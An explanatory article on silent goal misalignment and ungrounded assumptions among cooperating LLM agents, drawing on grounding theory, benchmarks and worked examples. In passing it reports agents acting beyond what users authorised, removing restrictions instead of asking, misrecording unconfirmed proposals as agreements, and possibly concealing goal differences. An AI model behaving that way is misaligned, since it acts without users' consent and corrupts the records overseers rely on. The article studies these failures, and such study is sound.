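# Silent goal misalignment and ungrounded assumptions in multi-agent LLM systems

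## Agents, goals and common ground: the basic terms

Silent goal misalignment and ungrounded assumptions are two kinds of coordination failure in systems where several AI agents, each built on a large language model, work together. In silent goal misalignment, the agents pursue different goals and none of them mentions it. An ungrounded assumption is a belief that an agent acts on as if its partners shared it, when no one has checked that they do. Either failure can make the joint result wrong even when every step in the record looks correct. *Dialogue is the Plan* (İnan, Alikhani and Sicilia, 2026), a short paper for the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), lists both among the recurrent failures of current agents. It explains them using older ideas from research on how people in conversation make sure they have understood each other.

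Teams of agents can now be very large. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes 1,000 agents that reproduced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem with general tools and a shared database. A person could hardly read everything the agents in such a team tell each other, so much depends on what the agents themselves notice and mention.

### What an agent can see

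A language model on its own turns an input into an output. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) treats the model as a function of its context, which is all the input available to it when it produces its next output. An agent is a language model that takes actions through tools, such as running a program or writing to a calendar. The harness is the software around the model. De Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, requires a harness to have four things: a loop of reasoning, action and observation; an interface to tools; management of what enters and leaves the context; and at least one control that works whether or not the model follows its instructions. By that definition, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, is a harness, and Claude is the model inside it.

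*Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes the loop of one harness. The harness first writes a system prompt, which contains standing instructions covering the agent's role, memory from earlier sessions, how to use each tool and the rules in force. It then assembles the conversation so far and sends it to the model. If the output calls for a tool, the harness runs the tool and adds the result to the context. If the output is a final answer, the harness delivers it. Finally, the harness checks the length of the context, compacts it if it exceeds the limit, and starts the loop again.

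An agent "believes" something only in the sense that its context contains it or its outputs assume it. If the context doesn't give a meeting's time zone, the agent can look it up with a tool, ask someone, or assume whichever time zone its training makes likely. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) says the harness should aim to supply everything useful for the task and nothing irrelevant or misleading. This is sensible, but it assumes someone upstream knows what will be useful.

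### How teams divide the context

Some teams are led by an orchestrator, an agent that divides the task and assigns the parts to helpers. Each assignment is a handoff, which means that one agent passes all or part of a task to another. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, a helper starts with a fresh context and does not see the user's conversation with the orchestrator or the files the orchestrator has already read. It receives the orchestrator's summary of the task, its own standing instructions and usually the project's written rules. Some built-in helpers do not receive the project rules, and the documentation advises users to restate any rule that must reach them, such as an instruction to ignore a certain directory. The harness also withholds the tool for asking the user questions, although a helper that meets an ambiguity may be able to message another agent. The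 exception is a fork, a helper that inherits the whole conversation and the parent's full set of tools.

Agents can also work as peers. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes an experimental feature in which a lead starts several teammates, who write to one another directly and claim jobs from a shared task list. Each teammate still has its own context, which does not include the lead's conversation history. Working as peers seems harder for current models. According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tool calls, with a defined input and output, but have trouble when their partners are long-lived equals with their own goals and no clear hierarchy.

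In a third arrangement, the agents serve different principals, meaning the people or organisations they act for. Abbaschian (2026), in *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection*, imagines a head of state who tells an AI assistant to write to the defence ministry, without specifying whether the letter should prepare an action or order one. The assistant chooses the more serious reading, an order, and does not mention that it had a choice. The ministry's own assistant treats the letter as a directive, and the minister takes the unhedged summary as a sign of urgency. Each reading is ordinary, but nothing in the chain prompts anyone to correct the first one, and the ministry's assistant never sees the original instruction.

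### "Schedule it for 2 PM"

İnan and colleagues open with a much smaller case, in which two agents are arranging a meeting. Agent A sends "Schedule it for 2 PM" and Agent B answers "Confirmed". They are in different time zones, but each assumes they share one. The paper names no cities, so suppose A acts for someone in Boston and B for someone in London, which is five hours ahead for most of the year.

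| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Took "2 PM" to mean | 2 PM in Boston (7 PM in London) | 2 PM in London (9 AM in Boston) |
| Took for granted | B is on Boston time | A is on London time |
| Sent | "Schedule it for 2 PM" | "Confirmed" |
| Did not check | B's time zone | A's time zone |

B adds the meeting to the calendar for 2 PM London time, and the software accepts the entry. A tells its principal that the meeting is set for 2 PM. Every tool call has succeeded, and each message is true as its sender meant it. The Londoner joins the call five hours before the Bostonian does.

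Each agent's belief about the other's time zone is an ungrounded assumption, meaning a belief that an agent acts on as if it were shared or confirmed when nobody has checked it. Such a belief can be true. If both principals had lived in Boston, the same two messages would have led to a meeting that everyone attended, but the assumption would still have been unchecked. The Boston exchange would get full marks on an outcome score, which measures whether the final result is right. Both exchanges would lose marks on a process measure, which assesses how the agents worked together, for instance whether B asked about the time zone before booking.

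A and B had the same goal, a meeting that both principals would attend. Silent goal misalignment is an unstated difference between the goals that agents pursue, or between an agent's goal and the intended one. In a variant of the example, both principals are in Boston, both agents can read both calendars, and both know that a contract is waiting for signature. A is trying to get the contract settled, but B is trying to keep its principal's afternoon as free as possible, so it books only fifteen minutes. The agents exchange exactly the same messages as before, and the contract stays unsigned.

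The two failures need different fixes. In the original case, B shares A's goal, so it will move the booking once it learns that A means Boston time. In the altered case, B already has the facts and would still book fifteen minutes if given more, because its goal differs from A's. Real cases can involve both failures. If B had chosen fifteen minutes because it guessed that A wanted only a quick word, an ungrounded assumption about A's goal would have caused the difference in goals.

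"Silent" means only that the difference goes unmentioned. Often nobody has noticed it, which Abbaschian calls undetected misunderstanding. An agent might also notice the difference and carry on without raising it, perhaps because its instructions don't call for that. Concealment is separate, because the agent deliberately hides the difference from its partner or its principal. A transcript can look the same in all three cases, since the difference goes unmentioned in each. An investigator needs further evidence to establish concealment, such as written reasoning in which the agent plans to withhold the difference.

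### Common ground and grounding

A and B lacked common ground, which is what the participants in a joint activity assume they share and assume the others also believe is shared. In the chapter *Common ground* (1996), the psychologist Herbert Clark treats it as necessary for everything people do together. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of tennis, where two players must assume that they share the rules, a perception of their surroundings and a commitment to the current game.

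The second half of the definition is the harder one to meet. Ye, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *An agent-based model of the formation and evolution of common ground*, distinguish shared knowledge, which each person holds privately, from common knowledge, where everyone knows a thing, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. In Andersen's tale the townsfolk could all see that the emperor had no clothes, but this became common knowledge only when a child blurted it out. No finite mind can work through the endless chain. On Clark's account, which Ye and colleagues adopt, people make do with a basis for it. A proposition *p* is common ground if some state of affairs *s* meets three conditions:

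1. all the participants are aware of *s*;
2. each of them can tell from *s* that the others are aware of it too;
3. each of them can also tell from *s* that *p* is true.

A calendar invitation marked "2 PM Boston time" would make the time zone common ground between agents A and B if it also listed both as having received it. Suppose instead that A's context and B's context each happened to contain a private note that "this meeting is on Boston time". The meeting would still happen as planned, but neither agent could tell that the other had the note. Agents with separate contexts are normally in this situation, even when they have the same facts.

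Grounding is the process by which partners establish that they have understood something well enough for the purpose at hand. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, describe it using recorded English conversations. In one, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She asks "have a car?", he says "yeah", and she then answers no. On Clark and Brennan's account, Alan had not managed to ask his question until Barbara showed that she understood it. A contribution to conversation therefore has a presentation phase, in which the speaker offers an utterance, and an acceptance phase, in which the partner gives evidence of having understood it. After the presentation, the partner may have missed the utterance, noticed it without hearing it correctly, heard it correctly without understanding it, or understood what the speaker meant.

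B's "Confirmed" is an acknowledgement, which Clark and Brennan count as positive evidence of understanding. The other common forms are a relevant next turn, such as an answer to a question, and continued attention. But an acknowledgement is weak evidence here, because it suggests only that B registered the words, not which hour B has in mind. Repeating the time back would not have helped either. Customers of British directory enquiries repeated the number they were given over 70% of the time, which works because a telephone number can be misunderstood only by getting a digit wrong. "2 PM" can be repeated correctly and still be understood in the wrong time zone. An alternative description, another technique Clark and Brennan list, would have exposed the problem. If B had replied "2 PM London time?", A could have seen how B understood the time and corrected it.

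Some signals in agent software are weaker still. According to Anthropic's documentation, the harness in Claude Code's teams reports a message as sent once it has written the message to the recipient's mailbox file. This is no evidence that the recipient understood it. When a teammate working in planning mode submits its plan to the lead, the harness approves the plan on arrival without the lead reviewing it, so the approval doesn't reflect any understanding of the plan.

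The amount of evidence people need that they have been understood depends on their purposes. Clark and Brennan's standard is mutual belief that the partner has understood "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes". Brennan, in *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers*, gives the example of Don, who will need stronger evidence that Michael has understood him if he really hates being stood up in public places. When less evidence will do, people try to minimise the joint work between an utterance and its acceptance, and they leave things vague when a partner can easily help to sort them out.

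That economy relies on repair, which means noticing and correcting a misunderstanding during an exchange. How much effort repair takes depends on the medium. Face to face, a puzzled look may prompt a repair. Email has no such cues, replies come late, and correction by the other party takes more effort, so people take more care before they send. Messages between agents are closer to email than to talk. An agent can learn how its partner understood a message only through an explicit grounding act, a move that builds or checks common ground, such as an acknowledgement or a clarifying question.

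A missing reply is also ambiguous. Ye and colleagues simulated a population whose members passed information to one another, and senders sometimes failed to perceive the receiver's response. When senders treated a missing response as acceptance and had many alternatives to choose from, common ground collapsed. When they treated it as rejection and often failed to perceive responses, the whole population settled on one common ground. The simulated agents represent people and follow simple rules, so the result is at most a reason to study how language-model agents treat an unanswered message.

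### Conversation as part of the plan

İnan and colleagues argue that current agents use conversation only to issue instructions and report results, while the planning happens in the model's own reasoning. They prefer to treat conversation as part of planning, so that agents make the plan together as they propose, acknowledge, repair and commit. Their argument starts from the ambiguity of goals stated in ordinary language, which nobody can fully clear up before work begins. They see some benefit in this ambiguity, because leaving things unspecified saves effort as long as the parties can repair what goes wrong. An agent that privately fills the gap with a default removes the chance for repair. B's "Confirmed" did not mention the time zone B had assumed, so A could not correct it.

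They find the same gap in existing designs. In ReAct, a scheme in which a model alternates between reasoning and acting, corrections come from the environment, not the user. The calendar accepted the 2 PM booking, so that feedback would have been reassuring. In Swarm, a multi-agent framework from OpenAI, a handoff transfers control but not context.

Requiring every message to state the time zone would prevent the 2 PM failure, with no need for a theory of dialogue. But İnan and colleagues argue that such formats try to write down every coordination assumption in advance, which takes a lot of work, and that they break when something comes up that the designer did not foresee. The fifteen-minute meeting supports their argument, since a time zone field would not have caught it. Some of the trouble also comes from what the harness supplies and permits. For example, a helper with no tool for asking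 the user will not ask, however good its model is at dialogue.

The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments or benchmarks, so it cannot establish how much of the failure its diagnosis explains. It presents the interface view only as "one important cause". It also assumes that agents act in good faith, and it excludes persuasion, manipulation and competition because the same behaviour may be strategic there. Its remedies are proposals, and they include explicit records of shared commitments (promises that one agent has made to another, that both have accepted, and that the other may rely on). Its claim that models ask too few questions is based on measurements from other studies.

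## Guessing instead of asking

Ungrounded assumptions often begin with something a person left out of a request. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) points out that people tend to leave out what seems obvious to them, even when the assistant could reasonably read the request in several ways. In *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis*, She, Liang and Kang (2026) give the example of a user who tells an agent to "handle" a request without giving details. The agent pays the user's overdue tickets, though it could also have rejected the request, told the user about it, or asked what to do.

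She and her colleagues call such a request underspecified, meaning that the words and the available context together don't settle what the user wants. A standing instruction to pay every ticket on the first of the month, for example, would have made the same words clear enough. Without such an instruction, they count the payment as misaligned, even though it fits one reading of the request, because nothing in the context supports that reading over the others.

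### How a guess becomes an agreement

Suppose an orchestrator receives the request and leaves the payment to a helper. The orchestrator's model interprets the request in the way its training and context make most likely, and writes to the helper: "Pay the three overdue tickets." The word "handle" is gone, so the helper has a clear instruction and no reason to question it. The helper replies "Confirmed", meaning only that it can make the payments. The orchestrator's context now contains an instruction followed by a confirmation, and it tells the user that it has dealt with the tickets. If the user doesn't object, the orchestrator will probably treat the next batch the same way. Someone reading the record later would think the user had chosen payment, although the user never did.

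Linguists call the helper's behaviour accommodation, which means going along with what a partner takes for granted. Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025), in *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, give the example of Peter asking Mary how old the king of France is. If Mary answers "65", Peter will conclude that she also believes France has a king. Accommodation usually keeps a conversation moving without causing problems, but it does cause them when the presupposition is false. Lachenmaier and colleagues asked three models loaded questions about German party politics. When asked whether voters resented the AfD's opposition to permanent border controls, Llama 3 8B described the voters' anger, although the AfD supports such controls.

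A second agent's agreement should provide some check on the first agent's guess, but how much depends on whether the two would make the same mistakes. Suppose a request has two readings and each agent picks the right one 80% of the time. If they choose independently, both are right in 64% of cases and both are wrong in 4%, so when they agree, they are right 94% of the time. Two copies of one model, however, learned their defaults from the same training. If they always choose alike, they are still right only 80% of the time, so their agreement adds nothing. Real pairs fall somewhere in between because their contexts differ and model outputs are partly random. A shared default does help agents match each other, since two copies that both assume Boston time will book the same hour, but it doesn't show that their principals meant Boston time.

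### How often models ask

Much of the evidence on this comes from models talking to people, not to other agents. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) took 100 human conversations from each of three collections, covering emotional support, English lessons and appeals for charity. For each turn by the supporter, teacher or persuader, GPT-3.5 wrote its own version from the same conversation history. GPT-4 then labelled the grounding acts in both versions. The model's turns were on average 77.5% less likely than the human ones to contain a grounding act.

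That figure equals the mean of three drops: 64.3% for follow-up questions, 83.4% for acknowledgements and 84.8% for clarifying questions. The last comes from the English lessons alone, because the model never asked for clarification in the other two collections. Clarifying questions were also fairly rare among people, at less than 4% of their turns in every collection, though they matter when clarification is needed.

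The same study examined preference optimisation, which trains a model on people's choices between alternative replies, as a possible cause. Such training could discourage questions, since a reply that asks a question may look less helpful than one that answers. The study concludes that preference optimisation erodes grounding, but its figures for one open model, Mistral, are mixed. In the emotional-support conversations, follow-up questions fell from 20% of turns to 16% after preference optimisation, while acknowledgements rose from 12% to 19%. The model also agreed less with people about where to use each of the three kinds of grounding act, though the margins of error were wide. This suggests that the training made the model worse at placing grounding acts, rather than simply reducing their number.

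*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) studied logs of real conversations with ChatGPT and Microsoft's Bing Chat rather than reconstructed ones. Users clarified in 6% of their turns and models in 2%, so the paper reports that models clarify three times less than people. But in a comparison set where a person played the assistant, that person also clarified in 2% of turns. The threefold gap is therefore better evidence of how much users had to clear up than of models asking less than a human assistant would. The sets cover different tasks, so any comparison is rough. Models and human assistants differed more in how often they gave more than the user had asked for, which models did in 45% of their turns and human assistants in 5%. In a chat, a long answer that covers several readings of a request can stand in for a question, but an agent can't cover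 several readings by making several payments.

An early correction or rewording by the user also predicted more of them later. In the ChatGPT logs, 12% of users' first turns were corrections or rewordings. After one such turn, the chance that the next would be another rose to 30%.

Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues used these logs to build RIFTS, a benchmark of 1,740 opening requests that tests whether a model asks a question when, and only when, it should. The models they tested, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 23%, below the 33% expected from random choice. They almost never asked, so they were right on 96% of the requests that needed no question but only 2% of the rest. The benchmark's labels come from a second model trained to forecast how users would react. Its forecasts are only modestly accurate, so some requests labelled as needing a question may not need one.

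Partners can also fail to ask about what they can't see. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, had 40 people solve puzzles with GPT-4.1. The helper knew the target pattern, and the worker had to build it from 24 similar-looking pieces. In half the sessions, the helper could see the worker's progress. Without this shared view, the pairs made significantly fewer clarifications and repairs, and they completed fewer puzzles correctly. In earlier studies, by contrast, human pairs who lost such a view asked and confirmed more to compensate.

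Two sessions in the logs may explain this. In one, a person asked "is that right?", and the model replied that it couldn't see the person's progress, then gave the next instruction. In another, a person had a striped piece turned by 90 degrees, but the model placed it the wrong way round again in the next puzzle. The people adapted by asking fewer questions themselves. This is discouraging for teams of agents with separate contexts, since they usually work like the pairs without a shared view. However, the result comes from a single model that is now old.

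*AM-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on underspecified tasks in several harnesses, reports that they asked for clarification in 8.5–10.7% of runs in most harnesses and in 26.6% in one, NullClaw. The rates varied about twice as much between harnesses as between models, chiefly because of NullClaw, so how often an agent asks depends partly on the software around it. *AM-Bench* also estimates that getting the requested information would help agents finish tasks more than it would stop them from violating constraints.

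Frontier models show signs of real improvement. *Empty Commitments* (2026) examines how models respond to requests they may have no means of carrying out, such as a request for a reminder. When models had to infer what their environment allowed, open models with 8–14 billion parameters failed in 45.9% of responses, compared with 4.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. When GPT-6.1 Sol had a scheduling tool, it often asked a question before acting. However, GPT-6.1 Sol graded its own replies, which may have lowered its measured failure rate. Noticing that a reminder tool is missing may also be easier than noticing that "handle" has four meanings.

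### When the guess goes into memory

Personal agents commonly condense past conversations into notes that they retrieve weeks later. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, tested whether agents that rely on such notes can still distinguish a proposal from an agreement. In one of their 160 scenarios, the assistant offers to decline future sales pitches without consulting the user. The user accepts the offer in one version and ignores it in another. When a pitch arrives weeks later, the agent should decline it in the first version and check with the user in the second. It gets credit only if it handles both versions correctly, so an agent that always acts or always asks scores zero.

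Across four models and four memory systems, no combination scored above 0.23 out of 1. Scores were still low when the full history replaced the notes, ranging from 0.03 to 0.14. The history showed that the user had never agreed, but the models mostly failed to act on that evidence. With the full history, agents were 23 to 44 percentage points more likely to carry out an arrangement that they had once proposed and the user had ignored than one they had never proposed.

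Notes can make this worse by changing who appears to have said what. Chen and colleagues also ran two complete personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis. When these agents kept a proposal that the user had ignored, they recorded it as confirmed information or as a fact about the user 86–100% of the time. Someone reading the notes then can't tell that the user never confirmed the proposal without going back to the conversation.

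Explicit labels showing which proposals the user had accepted helped most of the models. A DeepSeek model with reasoning switched on scored 0.07 when it received only the content of past proposals, and 0.73 when it also received the labels. Chen and colleagues used this finding to build an add-on called Grounding Layer, which records who proposed each arrangement, whether the user accepted it and where it applies, and checks that record before any consequential action. With the full history available, it raised the DeepSeek model's score from 0.06 to 0.56 and a Qwen model's from 0.13 to 0.49.

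Users in the synthetic test conversations either accept a proposal openly or ignore it, but real users are harder to read. In the ChatGPT logs, users implicitly accepted 41.3% of the assistants' proposals and did not take up another 24.3%, and agents treated the two cases similarly. A ledger that counted every silence as a refusal would also often be wrong.

### When a question is worth its cost

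An agent that asked about everything would be useless, so it needs some way of telling which gaps matter. Let *p* be the probability that its preferred reading is right, *L* the loss from acting on a wrong reading, and *c* the cost of asking. If the agent acts at once, it loses nothing with probability *p* and loses *L* with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected loss is (1 − *p*)*L*. If it asks, it pays *c* and then acts on the right reading. Asking is therefore better when

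(1 − *p*)*L* > *c*

or, put another way, when *p* is below 1 − *c*/*L*.

Suppose that a wrong guess wastes 60 minutes and a question takes 2. If the agent's guess is right with probability *p* = 0.90, acting at once wastes 0.10 × 60 = 6 minutes on average, so the agent should ask. At *p* = 0.98, it wastes 0.02 × 60 = 1.2 minutes on average, so the agent should go ahead. The break-even point is just under *p* = 0.967.

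That point depends on the stakes. If a wrong guess wastes only 10 minutes, the agent should ask when *p* is below 0.80, and if it wastes 600, when *p* is below about 0.997. An instruction such as "ask if you are less than 90% sure" therefore makes the agent ask too often when little is at stake and too rarely when much is. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) makes this criticism of fixed confidence thresholds and has agents weigh the expected gain from a question against the effort it demands of the user. In four settings, including medical diagnosis and flight booking, this method matched or beat the best hand-tuned thresholds. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces the underlying idea to work by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966.

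The simple rule makes several assumptions:

- the answer is correct and settles the matter;
- every wrong reading costs the same;
- the agent can ask now or not at all, and has no other way to find out;
- an average is the right thing to minimise, which is doubtful if one outcome would be ruinous;
- the agent knows *p*.

The first assumption is easy to relax. *CAPTURE* (2026), a study of how agents can tell real changes in a user's preferences from tampering with their memory, models a question as having a fixed cost and an answer that may be wrong. If the answer is wrong with probability *e* and the agent always follows it, the expected loss from asking is *c* + *eL*. In the example with *p* = 0.90, guessing loses 6 minutes on average. Asking loses 5 minutes if 5% of answers are wrong, so it is still the better choice. If 8% are wrong, asking loses 6.8 minutes and guessing is better. An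 agent could do better by weighing the answer against what it already believed instead of always following it.

*Proactive Service Agents* (2026) also gives a question no information value if the answer would not change what the agent believes, what it is authorised to do, or how it values its next actions. If the orchestrator asks a copy of itself with the same context what "handle" probably means, it is likely to get its own default back. Asking the user, or a helper that has seen the user's earlier messages, could change the decision. The condition includes authorisation because an agent may be sure of what the user would like and still need permission to do it.

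Overconfidence does more damage than the other faults. An agent that is 98% confident but right only 90% of the time will apply the rule correctly and guess, losing an average of 6 minutes per request when asking would have taken 2. Underconfidence does less damage. An agent that is 90% confident but right 98% of the time will ask every time, spending 2 minutes per request when guessing would have lost an average of 1.2. An unnecessary question can never waste more than *c*, while wrongly skipping a question can waste nearly all of *L*.

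An agent may never estimate *p*, because it hasn't noticed that the request left something unspecified. *LHAW* (2026), a benchmark that removes information from long tasks, concludes that current agents can't reliably recognise when something is missing, or ask only when the answer is worth the interruption. In some runs, the agents cut corners or removed restrictions instead of asking.

Instead of asking or guessing silently, an agent can state its assumption and proceed. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of research agents, distinguishes this response to an underspecified query from asking and from showing no sign of having noticed. Stating the assumption takes only the partner's time to read it, and it works if the partner catches any error before the action takes effect. Say reading takes half a minute and the partner catches four wrong assumptions in five. With *p* = 0.90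 and *L* = 60, the expected loss is 0.5 + 0.10 × 0.20 × 60 = 1.7 minutes, slightly less than for asking. If the partner catches only half of them, the expected loss is 3.5 minutes and asking is better. In the tickets example, the orchestrator would have to state its assumption to the user, since the helper has nothing to check it against.

### Getting agents to ask

The easiest way to get more questions is to prompt for them. Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues tried this on GPT-3.5 in the emotional-support conversations, and follow-up questions rose from 11% of its turns to 42%, well above the human rate of 28%. Clarifying questions reached only 1.2%, and rarely came where a person had asked one. Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues did better by adding the prompt only when their forecaster predicted trouble. With this method, a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 54% on RIFTS, far above the larger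 models. But the benchmark's requests were chosen using similar forecasters, which gave the method an advantage.

*ReSpAct* (Dongre, Yang and colleagues, 2024) extended ReAct, in which an agent reasons and acts, by letting the agent also talk to the user. Worked examples in the prompt showed the agent when it might ask a question or report progress. In AlfWorld, a text simulation of household chores, GPT-4o's average success rate over 134 games rose from 79.4% to 85.3%. On 100 shopping tasks, GPT-4o-mini's success rate rose from 8% to 12% with a simulated user and to 50% with a human one. The larger gain with a human suggests that tests with simulated users can badly underestimate how much good answers help. In a set of travel and restaurant bookings, GPT-4o-mini's success rate rose by three points, and the average conversation grew from 5.1 turns to 6.5.

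An agent that can ask also gets information that a silent agent lacks. The simulated user in AlfWorld might mention that a tomato was in the bin. Dongre and colleagues therefore gave the silent agent hints about where things were, and its success rate rose to 83.6%. The hints account for about 4 of the 6 points gained by asking. Most of the benefit in this setting seems to have come from knowing where to look, which an agent could also have learned by searching. The remaining difference of under two points might reflect better coordination.

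Training can go further than prompting. In *SpeakRL*, Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 25,000 synthetic booking conversations that contained deliberate ambiguities. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several attempts and training makes the ones that earn more reward more likely. The reward had two parts, neither of which depended on whether the model completed the booking. The first was for correctly marking off its private reasoning and its question to the user. The second was a score from another model, which judged whether the question was relevant, clear and specific, and whether it moved the task forward.

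Even so, the model's booking success rate rose from 25.6% to 46.2%, and the average conversation shrank from 8.1 turns to 5.8, so a well-aimed question can save time overall. Training the model to imitate good conversations barely helped, raising the rate to 28.8%. A simpler method, which trained the model on pairs of conversations with and without the clarifying question, reached 45.7%, well within the margin of error of the full method, so the contrast between asking and failing to ask may matter more than the training algorithm.

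The SpeakRL reward leaves out *c* from the ask-or-act rule, so it doesn't penalise needless questions. A turn without a question also can't earn full marks for format. Acikgoz and colleagues acknowledge that this could encourage a model to ask too much. The tests might not reveal the problem, since they used conversations from the same collection as the training data, and a simulated user doesn't get annoyed. Coding agents also ask more when they are struggling, so a high number of questions isn't a good sign in itself.

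Questions can even make matters worse. In *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, Sikes and Sreedharan (2026) built 500 planning problems in which a robot has been told only some of a person's goals. The models were given the robot's goals and the plan the person expected it to follow, which offered clues to the person's other goals. When prompted to name all the person's goals, none of the models asked a question first. This is weak evidence about whether models ask questions on their own initiative, because the prompt called for an immediate answer. In a second experiment, the models were prompted to ask questions, and a DeepSeek model that knew the goals replied.

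The effect varied with the model and the type of problem. With one wording of the prompt, Gemma-4-26B's share of fully correct answers on block-stacking problems rose from 11% to 47%. With the same wording, Qwen3.5-27B's share on planetary rover problems fell from 43% to 32%. After asking, both models were more likely to add goals that the person didn't have. Some of these errors came from faulty replies, such as one that said the problem file's list of goals was complete. Other replies listed every goal, so part of the improvement came from copying rather than inference. The results fit the version of the rule that allows for unreliable answers, in which guessing is better than asking if the informant is bad enough.

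ProvenanceGuard checks each proposed action before it takes effect, without trying to change the agent's usual behavior. It looks for support in the context for the choice of tool, the details filled in and the interpretation of the request, and it can block the action and have the user consulted. On one set of misaligned actions, its error rate was 2.1%, against 44.3% for a model simply asked to judge them. On another set, the rates were 18.7% and 32.4%. These rates cover wrong tools and wrong details as well as unsupported interpretations, so they don't show how well it catches unsupported interpretations alone.

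### Deliberate friction, and the case for leaving things unsaid

A clarifying question works only if someone has noticed a gap. Friction is a broader remedy, in which an agent deliberately slows the group down and asks it to justify something it is taking for granted. *Collaborate, Deliberate, Evaluate* (Nath, Graff and Krishnaswamy, 2026) tested this on groups of GPT-4o agents by adding an extra agent to intervene. In one task, a classic reasoning puzzle, the group sees four cards, A, D, 4 and 7, and must decide which to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel has an even number on the back. Many people choose A and 4, but the right answer is A and 7. In a sample conversation, the intervening agent asks whether the 4 would reveal anything about vowels, and the group drops that card.

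Nath and colleagues argue that the usual training methods are poorly suited to an agent that intervenes in a group. These methods assume that a model's action has its effect directly, but a group may resist or reinterpret an intervention. They compared six ways of training the intervening agent, including FAAF, which is designed for friction. On the stricter measure of accuracy in the card task, FAAF scored 0.485 and the best of the others scored 0.418. When the prompt made the group modify every intervention, the scores were 0.526 and 0.474. In a second task, working out the weights of blocks, FAAF produced clearly more common ground than the other methods under forced modification (8.3 agreed propositions against 5.8 for the runner-up), but not under ordinary conditions. The published comparison covers only groups with an intervening agent, so it can't show whether friction is better than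 none.

One objection to all these methods is that questions and pauses are a nuisance. Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues concede that an agent that grounded everything would be irritating, and Dongre and colleagues warn that relying too much on the user could make an agent inefficient and frustrating. Research on human conversation supports the objection up to a point. People try to minimize their joint effort, which Clark and Brennan call the principle of least collaborative effort. But Poelitz and colleagues explain that composing a perfect message often takes more joint effort than offering a provisional one and letting the partner ask about it.

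The ask-or-act rule shows why leaving things unsaid depends on mistakes being easy to fix. *L* is the total loss from a wrong guess, including the work of correcting it. If the user would notice a mistaken payment at once and could reverse it in a minute, *L* is one minute, and a two-minute question is never worthwhile, however unsure the agent is. The puzzle pairs with a shared view were close to this situation because the helper could see a wrong piece and correct it. In a team of agents with separate contexts, a wrong guess may stay hidden while other agents build on it, and *L* grows with the work they will have to redo. An agent that is 98% sure should still ask a two-minute question if redoing that work would take more than 100 minutes.

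## How agents on one task come to pursue different goals

A wrong guess about a request may affect only a detail, such as a time zone. But sometimes an agent guesses wrongly about the purpose of the task, and then works towards a different result from its partners or its user. Guessing is one of several ways this can happen.

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, point out that when people say an agent "plans", they mean only that it produces outputs they would associate with planning in a human. Similarly, an agent's goal here means the result that its choices favour. A single choice can be misleading evidence of that goal, because an agent that never heard about a deadline will book the same late flight as an agent that gives the deadline no weight.

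### Two readings of an open goal

Anthropic gives the example of the request "buy me new shoes", which has unstated limits on size, budget and delivery time. Suppose one agent picks the shoes and another pays for them. The first has seen the user's messages about a wedding on Saturday, so it looks for a pair that can arrive by Friday. The second has seen only the user's monthly budget, so it chooses the cheapest delivery. Both agents would describe their task as buying the shoes, so the difference would not show in their messages.

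Precise targets can leave agents just as much room to pursue different goals if the targets conflict. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had agents write a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000 and discharging one costs $500. The program should catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. In the test set of 100 patients, 28 have sepsis, so the program must treat at least 27 to meet the first target, which brings the average cost to at least $1,445. If it keeps to the budget, it can treat at most 14 patients and will miss at least half the cases. The instructions don't specify which target takes priority, so a coder who tunes the program for cost and one who tunes it for catching sepsis can both cite them in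 support.

Copies of one model are less likely to pursue different goals because they share defaults. When Anthropic started 30 agents at once on building a game, 18 of them named a code branch "mvp-game-loop". But an orchestrator makes agents' goals more likely to diverge whenever it divides a task, because it gives the agents different roles.

### A condition lost in the handoff

In this constructed example, a user asks an orchestrator for the cheapest flight that arrives before 6 PM. The orchestrator tells a search agent to "find the cheapest flight". Four flights are on sale:

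| Flight | Fare | Arrival |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | $260 | 1:10 PM |
| 205 | $210 | 4:30 PM |
| 318 | $165 | 7:15 PM |
| 422 | $140 | 9:40 PM |

The user wants flight 205. The search agent returns flight 422, which is the cheapest. A checking agent compares the fares and confirms this. A booking agent buys the ticket at the quoted price, and the orchestrator reports that it has booked the cheapest flight. Every step after the handoff correctly follows the instruction the orchestrator passed on. If the ticket is non-refundable, the user has to buy flight 205 as well and pays $350 in total instead of $210.

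Ten more checking agents would also approve flight 422 if they all received the shortened instruction, but a single agent that checked the flight against the user's own words would reject it. Tests can also miss the fault. If the cheapest flight happens to land before 6 PM on six days out of ten, the system will book the right flight 60% of the time, even though the orchestrator always drops the condition.

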